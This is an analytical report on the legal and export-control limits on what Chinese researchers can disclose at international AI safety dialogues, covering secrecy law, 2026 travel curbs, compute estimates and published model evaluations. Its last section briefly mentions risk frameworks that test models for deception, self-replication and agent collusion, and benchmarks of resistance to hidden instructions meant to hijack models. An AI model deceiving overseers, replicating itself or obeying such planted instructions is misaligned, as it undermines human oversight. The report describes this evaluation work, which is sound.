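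If the professor does hold a secret-related post, Article 45 requires her to get approval before she leaves the country. Her university's personnel and secrecy offices give their opinions, and then whoever has authority over personnel and foreign-affairs matters at her level decides. The approving body must refuse if the relevant authorities think her departure would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Because the test concerns the effect of her departure, she could be refused even if her slides are harmless. Neither the law nor the regulations set a deadline for the decision, so if an organiser invites her only three weeks ahead, approval may not come in time.

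Secret-related personnel must also take secrecy training before they travel and promptly report "relevant circumstances" abroad, a phrase the regulations do not define. Foreign participants should assume that a secret-related colleague may have to describe the meeting, including what they said.

The exit approval requirement dates back to at least 2010. The 2010 text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) has the rule in almost the same words as the 2024 revision, although WilmerHale's 2024 briefing presented it as new.

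### Slides, papers and answers

The professor's university must also check her material. The 2010 law required institutions to follow secrecy rules when they published information. Article 35 of the 2024 law explicitly requires them to conduct a secrecy review of anything they intend to publish. The implementing regulations require each institution to designate a reviewing body, set a procedure, and examine the material item by item before release.

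The duty applies to state organs and to institutions that deal with state secrets. This usually includes large public universities, but a private company with no classified work is not covered.

In practice, an academic would probably submit her abstract, slides and any accompanying paper to her school, which would pass difficult cases to the secrecy office. The reviewers there may know the secrecy rules much better than machine learning. Like the officials who classify documents, they can be punished for letting a secret out but risk almost nothing by deleting a harmless slide.

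Review works for prepared material but badly for conversation, because no reviewer has seen the answers a researcher gives to unexpected questions. For example, someone in London might ask her how her results change with a stronger model.

Joint statements, like those of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, pose a similar problem because drafting often continues until the last day. It is unclear whether Article 35 applies to a professor who signs in her own name, since her university is not the publisher. A cautious professor would want to see a near-final draft before leaving China, and would be reluctant to accept a late addition on a subject such as training compute.

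Besides rules on foreign exchange like Southwest Jiaotong University's, universities have routine secrecy training, which also reaches people with no foreign contacts. China University of Mining and Technology circulates a study pack every month. The May 2024 pack counted as two hours of training and included cases of people who had leaked or stolen secrets. The university told every unit to organise sessions for staff and students, especially secret-related personnel. A professor who hears such cases every month will probably be careful about what she says abroad, even if her slides passed review unchanged.

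### The retired official

The retired official's position depends on what he did before he retired, and when. Under Article 46, when someone leaves a secret-related post, the institution must hold a reminder talk, take back documents and equipment, cancel access to classified systems and set a restricted period (*tuomi qi*, literally a "declassification period"). During that period, the person may not take a job or leave the country in violation of the rules. The travel limit was new in 2024, as the 2010 law mentioned only employment.

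The state broadcaster CCTV reported that people in the restricted period "are not allowed to work or leave the country", according to Radio Free Asia (2024). The statute's wording is weaker. It forbids only travel that breaks the rules, which seems to leave room for approved trips. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* also describes the limit as a restriction under applicable rules for a stipulated time. WilmerHale points out that the limit can continue after retirement.

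The law does not set the length of the restricted period. Institutions commonly use six months to a year for the general grade, one to two years for the important grade and two to three for the core grade. In a 2018 case, a rocket-engine researcher surnamed Zhang left an aerospace institute in Xi'an for a private company that offered him about eight times his salary. The institute announced that he was an "important" secret-related person with a two-year restricted period. Xie Decheng (2021), a legal scholar, discusses the case in a Chinese law journal and objects that employers decide a matter in which they have a stake, and that employees are not properly compensated for losing some of their freedom to choose a job. He proposes an outside panel to settle disputes. The 2024 law added a right to compensation, but the institution still sets the length of the period.

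An official who retired five years ago would therefore probably be past the restricted period. He may still need his former institution's permission to travel, since Party and personnel rules on private travel cover many retired senior officials, and some institutions keep these officials' passports. He must also keep any secrets he learned for as long as they remain secret. The regulations forbid him to use those secrets in providing services to anyone, so a paid consultancy for a foreign think tank is riskier than attending a workshop unpaid.

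Unlike the professor, a retired official may have nobody with a clear statutory duty to review his remarks, because Article 35 binds institutions and he may no longer belong to one. But many retired officials take positions at university research centres, and a talk given for such a centre would need review.

### The company researcher and the 2026 travel curbs

On the published rules, the company researcher should have the easiest time. If her employer does no classified work, she is not secret-related, Article 35 does not apply, and she needs only the company's permission to travel and speak. (Some private companies do take classified contracts, and their staff on those contracts come under the same rules as the professor.)

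Reporting from the past two years suggests that senior people in her industry face further controls. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States and its allies. This was advice rather than a ban, and HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？* ("The China-US AI race: is the fight to keep talent reaching families?"), a reprint from the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, recounts the two reasons given for it. Officials feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, and that a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips.

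On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had gone beyond advice and begun to require certain people doing advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Business Today (2026), summarising Bloomberg's account, adds that officials chose people by their relevance to national technology priorities, not by job title alone.

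On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel curbs to the families of some AI and chip executives. Spouses, children and other direct relatives must get approval even for short trips, according to the story, which The Business Times carried as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the requirement applied to every restricted person's family, but said officials planned to add more people over time.

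Both reports rest on unnamed sources. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the first, and that the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment on the second. The curbs are probably real, because the reports are consistent with each other and two of the second report's sources said that officials had already notified several people about their families' travel. No agency has published the criteria or the number of people affected, so the scale of the curbs is unknown.

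It is also unclear how new the family rule is. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that as far as he knew, this was the first time China had extended such limits to relatives. Bloomberg reported that similar curbs had long affected the families of prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and state-company executives. The rule may therefore be new only for the private sector.

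For a dialogue organiser, who is on the list matters more than how many people are on it. Chief scientists and founders, who could commit a company to sharing a test result or reporting an incident, are much more likely to be listed than mid-level safety researchers, who may never be. Organisers may find that Chinese companies will still send someone, but not someone who can make such commitments.

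### Orders No. 841 and No. 837

No published rule openly creates the approval system that Bloomberg described. Officials could have designated the people concerned as secret-related. They could also rely on Article 12 of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure may endanger national security or interests.

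Some of the press coverage set the curbs beside Order No. 841, which Premier Li Qiang signed in July 2026. The official summary in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) emphasises orderly administration and travellers' rights. Article 4 allows the authorities to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

- The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts six months to three years.
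- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers China's national security and interests. A State Council department or a provincial government can impose a ban of six months to three years, counted from the person's return.
- The person has violated rules such as those on export control or technology trade, and this may endanger industrial or technological security. The Commerce Ministry and other State Council departments can impose the ban, and the order sets no maximum length.

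The second ground could cover something said at a conference. If the authorities decided that a delegate had unlawfully provided intelligence to foreigners at a conference in London, they could bar her from leaving China for up to three years. The text does not appear to require a trial first.

The third ground has worried the AI industry more. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue that it is narrower than people fear, because it requires an actual violation as well as a possible danger to security, and the authorities may not stop someone solely because of her occupation or employer. They also conclude that the order creates no new system of exit approval. The order's wording supports both conclusions.

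Their reading does not rule out what Bloomberg reported, because needing approval to travel differs from being under an exit ban. Song and Guan draw this distinction for public officials. An employer's refusal is an internal matter, while a ban takes effect at the border once a competent authority has notified immigration. An employer's permission does not prevent another authority from imposing a ban. The company researcher could therefore need approval even if she is not under a ban, and she could be stopped at passport control even if her company has approved the trip.

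Under Article 6, the authorities must give a banned person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and means of redress. They can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI case could easily fall under that exception, so the people this section covers may be the least likely to receive notice.

It therefore matters what counts as a technology export violation. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, portable devices and even oral communications could transfer controlled technology, and to keep written records of what a traveller may discuss. This is sensible advice for workshops too. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the controlled list, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export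 curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft exempts research already in the public domain, so it should pose little risk to a speaker who keeps to published papers, but it might pose a risk to a researcher who helps foreign colleagues reproduce an unpublished training method.

Order No. 837, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026 and is more relevant to companies than to conferences. Reed Smith (2026), an international law firm, says Article 13 applies export control and data rules to the staff, technical guidance and training that investors provide for overseas projects. The activities it lists include "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the translation quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A workshop organised by a British charity is not an overseas investment. But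 if the researcher's company has a London office and she spends the week before the workshop training its engineers, that part of the trip could fall under the order, and a cautious legal department may refuse the whole trip.

| Traveller | Permission needed | Who grants it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, any post | Leave for a work trip | University | The university's own judgement |
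| Professor, secret-related post | Exit approval | The authority for personnel and foreign-affairs approvals at her level | A finding that her trip would endanger security or cause major losses |
| Professor, slides and papers | Secrecy review | The university's reviewing body | Any item that may be secret |
| Retired official, restricted period | Travel allowed by the applicable rules | Not specified in the State Secrets Law | The period has not ended |
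| Retired official, afterwards | Often leave for private travel | Usually his former institution | Party and personnel rules |
| Company researcher | Leave to travel and speak | Employer | Trade secrets, export control advice |
| Company researcher on the government's list | Travel approval | "Relevant authorities", unnamed | Unpublished criteria |

An exit ban under Order No. 841 overrides every permission in the table.

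### Has anyone missed a dialogue?

Very few cases are on the public record. The closest are two that the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to that month's AI summit in Paris, and the founder of another leading Chinese AI company had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The cancelled trip is a case of official pressure, though the Journal named neither the founder nor the event. Liang's refusal is weaker evidence, because he rarely appears in public and may not have wanted to go.

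In March 2026 the Chinese government barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, from leaving China while it reviewed the company's $2 billion sale to Meta. The state is therefore willing to stop AI entrepreneurs from leaving, but this dispute was about an acquisition. Neither of Bloomberg's reports on the 2026 curbs names a person who was refused permission or a conference that lost a speaker.

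This silence is weak evidence in either direction. A refused applicant has good reason to tell organisers she has a scheduling conflict, and an absence may equally be due to a British or American visa refusal. Most of the well-documented meetings with strong Chinese participation, including the Singapore conference of April 2025 and the Shanghai dialogue that July, took place before the 2026 curbs. Organisers have better data than journalists. They could show whether the curbs have affected the dialogues, without naming anyone, by comparing the number of Chinese company researchers who accepted invitations and then withdrew before early 2026 with the number who did so afterwards.

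## What can Chinese participants say about computing power and chips?

A Chinese researcher at a foreign workshop can say a good deal about compute without much legal risk, because ministries, listed companies and model developers have already published a lot. She can quote China's total computing power, her employer's capital spending if it is a listed company, and often the size of its last open-weight model. She will probably not say how many chips of each type the company owns, where they are, or who sold them to it. This is largely because of American export controls, which probably matter more than secrecy law for private companies.

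### The national total

China's industry ministry publishes a figure for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, in exaflops ($10^{18}$ calculations a second). The figure means little unless the speaker also gives the precision of the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, is about fifteen times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers. China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, based on 32-bit calculations, as official totals then were. Six months later the ministry reported 788 exaflops, based on 16-bit calculations.

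Most of that jump comes from a change of unit. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur had already estimated about 725 exaflops for 2024 in 16-bit terms. A delegate who quoted the two official figures together, in good faith, would suggest a ninefold expansion in half a year.

### What companies and developers publish

Listed companies disclose spending figures. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Zhipu's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 showed that computing services made up about 70% of its research spending. Neither figure shows which chips the money pays for.

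Technical reports are more useful, because an outsider can estimate a training run from two numbers that developers of open-weight models often publish:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. The factor of six is a rule of thumb, based on about two calculations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. Many Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count. The table applies the formula to figures from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) and Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025).

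| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Chips disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,048 Nvidia H800s, 2.8 million chip-hours |
| Qwen3 (largest) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | None |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | H800s, number not given |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ | None |

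DeepSeek gave enough detail to check the total computation. Its 2.8 million chip-hours are about $10^{10}$ chip-seconds, so a total of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ calculations would require each chip to average $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ a second, a third of its 16-bit peak. That rate is believable, so the chip-hours are consistent with the total.

The figures cover one training run, not all the chips a company owns. DeepSeek's report excluded earlier research and experiments from its cost estimate, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis guessed in January 2025 that the company had access to around 50,000 advanced chips, about 25 times the number in the report. Chinese developers can evidently admit to a shortage in public. Moonshot's staff said in an online Q&A in November 2025 that American rivals had more and better chips, and DeepSeek conceded in its V3.2 report that the model was trained with less compute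 than the leading closed models.

### Why the type of chip is dangerous to name

DeepSeek could name the H800 because Nvidia had sold it legally. The United States restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed the H800, with slower links between chips, to stay within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, explains that the rules of October 2023 reinforced the earlier controls, and these rules covered the H800 too. The chip's type and date of purchase therefore show whether the sale was lawful. It is harmless to mention an H800 bought in mid-2023, but an H100 bought in 2024 suggests that somebody broke American law.

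Later rules extended further up the supply chain. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for the factories that make and package chips. Policy has also loosened at times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

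Chinese chips are also a risky subject. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, "risks violating" American rules. It also warned that a foreign firm that trains models for Chinese companies could be added to the Entity List, the American export blacklist, if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A developer who boasts about training on Ascend may please Beijing but create problems for partners abroad.

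Smuggling makes questions about chips more sensitive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the export controls. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If a workshop participant casually mentioned 3,000 H100s in Inner Mongolia, the remark would give investigators a lead to the reseller, the data centre and the speaker's employer.

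### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid most of this by renting computing power. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from early 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that much of Malaysia's new data centre capacity was for Chinese firms.

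The rule that the Commerce Department released three days before the Shenzhen summit closes much of that route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Based on DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours, 750 such chips would need about five months to repeat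 its training run.

The rule also covers chips already in place if a data centre starts using them for such a customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date. Data centres that already served such customers have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products, but a company must file with the agency to use the exclusion.

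A supplier's knowledge of a prohibited use can trigger the licence requirement. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre withholds the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. If a Chinese engineer mentions at a dialogue in Singapore that her company trains on 2,000 rented chips in Johor, someone from the supplier may be in the room. Her remark could give the supplier that knowledge, and her company might lose its cluster.

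### Three reasons for four silences

Secrecy law, fear of American sanctions and ordinary commercial secrecy all discourage disclosure, but in different proportions for each kind of fact.

Secrecy law is usually a weaker reason for a private company to withhold its chip counts by type than commercial secrecy or sanctions. The company withholds the count of chips it bought legally because rivals would like to know how much it can train, and it withholds the count of any others because of sanctions.

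Cluster locations are less secret than outsiders assume. Local governments advertise data centres to attract investment, and public tenders often name the site. A location becomes sensitive when it is linked to a particular tenant or to restricted chips. A nationwide list also carries the risk that combining data will reveal state secrets, which Article 36 of the State Secrets Law addresses.

Where restricted chips came from is almost entirely a sanctions matter. Disclosing it may also cause some embarrassment with Beijing because, according to a November 2025 Reuters report, the government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips.

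Military and state security clusters are the only category that the State Secrets Law clearly prohibits people from discussing. A civilian scientist who knows something about them cannot lawfully share it.

A confidentiality agreement may satisfy a company's lawyers, but it would not stop American investigators from demanding an American participant's notes. It also does not authorize anyone to share Chinese state secrets, which only a Chinese institution can clear for disclosure.

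### The supercomputers that left the list

China has faced this issue before with supercomputers. Computer scientists have published the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, twice a year since 1993. Owners run a standard test and submit the results, so the ranking omits machines whose owners do not enter them.

A Chinese machine first led the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2010, and Chinese machines held first place for five years from 2013. *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times, recounts how the United States blacklisted four supercomputing centres in 2015, leading manufacturers in 2019 and seven more organisations in 2021.

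*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026) dates the end of Chinese submissions to the TOP500 list to 2023, but the most important machines were missing before then. In October 2021 the specialist press reported that two new systems, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had each passed one exaflop on the standard test that spring. Either would have ranked first, but neither has ever appeared on the list.

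Outsiders still learned a lot about these machines, partly from Chinese scientists. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on the new Sunway machine. The paper they presented at an American conference put the number of processor cores at about 42 million. The machine's owner had kept it out of a ranking, but its users described it in print. Researchers need to describe their equipment to publish, so a reviewer who approves the paper also approves the description.

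China returned to the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, when LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it was still first in November. Its operators disclosed 13,789,440 cores. Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, gives 304 cores per processor, so anyone can calculate that the machine has 45,360 processors. The operators did not disclose who designed the processor, which sanctions make dangerous to reveal. Observers think Huawei did, but the centre has not confirmed it. Naming the designer might also point to the factory, which could face American penalties.

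*China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the analyst Ma Jihua, who attributed China's earlier silence about its supercomputers to foreign sanctions and caution about disclosure, and said that progress with domestic chips had made this restraint unnecessary. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. Both explanations imply that disclosure is a policy choice. China tightened its State Secrets Law in 2024 and its flagship supercomputer returned to the ranking two years later, so the text of the law cannot explain either the silence or its end.

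China is selective about which supercomputers it discloses. It had 18 systems on the November TOP500 list, against 163 American ones. According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) ("The dullest TOP500 ever, but with a small Chinese surprise"), the entry for one newcomer names its domestic chips, which come from Hygon and MetaX. Some American companies also stay off the list. Andrew Rohl, who directs Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, told Liu (2026), in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, that xAI, Google and some defence sites do so for reasons of sensitivity or cost.

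Even a complete list would reveal little about AI. LineShine contains no advanced AI chips and came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work.

### Asking questions inside China

Outsiders who want to fill the gaps by asking people in China face a separate rule, the State Council's regulation on industrial and supply chain security (Order No. 834), which took effect in April 2026. Article 13 lets the authorities act against any organisation or person who breaks Chinese rules when investigating or collecting information on supply chains in China. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), those rules include "relevant state provisions", a loose category that may extend beyond published regulations.

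Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026), from the large Chinese firm Zhong Lun, calls Article 13 a ban on unauthorised audits. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) argues that it creates no new prohibition and only ties supply chain surveys to existing security and counter-espionage law. The wording supports CMS's reading, since Article 13 applies only to conduct that already breaks another rule and sets no penalty of its own. But those other rules are strict. In 2023 the Beijing statistics bureau fined Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, about 10.7 million yuan for conducting foreign-related surveys without approval.

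Whether an outsider may collect information on Chinese computing power depends on where and how they do it. A researcher in Washington who counts data centres from satellite photographs is not obviously collecting information inside China. If she pays a Shanghai consultancy to phone data centre operators and ask which chips they use, the consultancy may need a survey licence, and its staff could be accused of providing intelligence. A Chinese professor who circulates a questionnaire on chip supplies for a foreign partner takes a similar risk. According to Sidley's *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* (2026), routine checks on a customer are likely to remain defensible, but supply chain mapping, sourcing queries and production-capacity assessments need care. A survey of national compute would involve all three. Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*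 (2026) reports that investigations often begin with an unannounced visit and a demand for access to computer systems, so a dialogue's local partner might not be able to keep its notes private.

The American and Chinese rules can also conflict. The November rule pushes suppliers to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and some of that information is in China. If a supplier then cuts off a Chinese customer, Article 15 of Order No. 834 lets the authorities investigate the supplier for interrupting normal transactions. Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) describes the procedure the Commerce Ministry issued in June for such cases, which allows inspections outside China.

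### Estimating the country's AI compute

The official total for mid-2025 gives a starting point. An H100 performs just under $10^{15}$ 16-bit calculations a second, so

$$\frac{788 \times 10^{18}}{0.99 \times 10^{15}} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ H100 equivalents.}$$

The true figure could be much lower. Chipmakers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip half the calculations, which doubles the number on the data sheet. If data centres reported those speeds to the ministry, the total would fall to 400,000.

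It could also be higher, because the ministry does not say whether its total includes smuggled chips, whose owners have reason not to report them. If it does not, it might miss 300,000 chips, a number towards the upper end of the think tank's range for 2024. A domestic total would also exclude chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Patel put Malaysia's additions over a few years at about three gigawatts. If a tenth of that served Chinese customers, it would power about 200,000 more chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. Adding the smuggled and rented chips would bring the total to 1.3 million.

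The plausible range is therefore 400,000 to 1.3 million. The most important missing fact is the number of chips of each type. With it, an analyst could look up each chip's speed instead of relying on the ministry's units, and could see whether the count included smuggled chips. Estimating the overseas share would still require customer lists from data centres.

Other evidence does not narrow the range much. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim found that China had about 15% of the performance of the AI clusters in their data, but they estimated that the data covered only 10–20% of the world total. They anonymised the Chinese entries. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the TOP500 organisers cite an estimate that five American companies owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, which would leave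 29% for China and every other country and company. The official total has also grown quickly since, to about 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. The stock of chips is also an imperfect measure of the ability to train frontier models, because many Chinese chips are in small or half-idle data centres.

### Which safety proposals need the figures

Thresholds for single training runs can work to some extent without any confidential disclosure. The four models in the table fall below the European Union's $10^{25}$ threshold. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which gives about $7 \times 10^{24}$. The formula leaves out the later stages of training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results, and GLM-5 is close enough to the threshold for this omission to matter. If a developer keeps its strongest model closed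 and publishes neither its active parameters nor its training tokens, outsiders can only guess how much computing power its training used.

A limit on a whole country's training would be hard to verify by counting chips. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody would train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. At the rate DeepSeek achieved per chip, a developer could break the agreement in ninety days with about 39,000 H100-class chips. Outside estimates of China's total differ by 900,000, so nobody could detect a hidden cluster of that size by subtracting the known chips from the total. A pause in training, a cap on new data centres or a register of large clusters would be hard to verify for the same reason. Chinese observers can count American chips more easily, from company filings and sales, but they could not rule out a secret government cluster either. Some methods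 of checking might let each side confirm a limit without publishing its inventory, but each government would first have to declare which data centres it has.

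## What can they say about model capabilities and safety tests?

Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best AI models, so foreigners can check a model much more easily than a data centre. A Chinese engineer at a workshop can quote her company's published scores without much worry, and a British official there may have run the same model himself. She has to be more careful about unreleased models, internal safety test results, and anything her company has reported to the government.

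### What the developers publish

Chinese developers publish a lot about how capable their models are and much less about how dangerous they might be. A new release usually comes with scores in coding, mathematics and science, alongside those of American rivals. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reports, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had also tested its models internally for frontier risks. It adds that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such findings. If the source is right, at least one leading developer had results that it did not publish.

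Zhipu, now called Z.ai, changed its practice within two months. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, compared its own findings with the developer's. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards, or agent security, which is a model's resistance to hidden instructions in emails and documents meant to hijack it.

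GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained it to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and it held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this time the company published scores on two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. It also published an online ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

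In August, Z.ai published what it had left out in June, probably because it had a cyber product to promote and a delay to explain. China's secrecy rules did not change between those months.

Other developers have announced changes to their models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. A company can hardly know that it has reduced an ability unless it tested the model before and after, and those test results would be more useful to a safety dialogue than the announcement.

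Outside graders have found it easier to score policies than test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a list of criteria to the frameworks published by twelve companies, which state what risks each company looks for, what thresholds would make it act and when it would pause. The scores measure what companies have promised to test. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, tried to grade companies' practices as well. A panel of outside experts read public documents and the companies' survey answers, then gave each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D overall and Alibaba a D-minus, while the best American companies received a C-plus. Companies lose marks for not disclosing information, so readers cannot tell from a low grade whether a developer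 ran no tests or ran them privately.

### What the institutes publish

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes far more about dangerous capabilities than the companies do. It wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI that defines red lines and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is approaching a red line. Test results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model can be released with ordinary precautions, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, and a red one needs limits on development or deployment.

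Shanghai AI Lab's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas: cyber offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. It placed every model in the green or yellow zone. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

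Version 2.0 of the framework appeared in July 2026, and Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models that November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that developers who release a model's weights must assess the most dangerous version a well-resourced team could make from them, because further training can remove the model's refusals. A capability that would be tolerable behind a company's own controls may therefore be too dangerous to release openly. The paper also recommends that model cards, the summaries developers publish with a model, state whether the model reasons at length before answering, whether the safety monitor reads that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

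Z.ai's staff co-wrote these recommendations, so its engineers can discuss them abroad. But foreign listeners cannot learn the company's thresholds from the framework, because it sets them through an overall judgement about the model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences. The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

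Concordia also runs a monitoring platform, started in late 2025, that tracks how Chinese and foreign models score on benchmarks for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In Beijing, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, present a frontier-risk benchmark of their own. They work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and at bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. (Both cities' institutes belong to the network that represents China in meetings with foreign AI safety institutes.)

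State-linked testers disclose less about individual models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, assessed fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT rated two of them high-risk, nine medium and three low, and put one in its safest class, "controllable". But CAICT has anonymised most of the results in its research reports. For example, the rate of harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. Because the model is unnamed, foreign scientists cannot ask its developer whether it fixed the fault.

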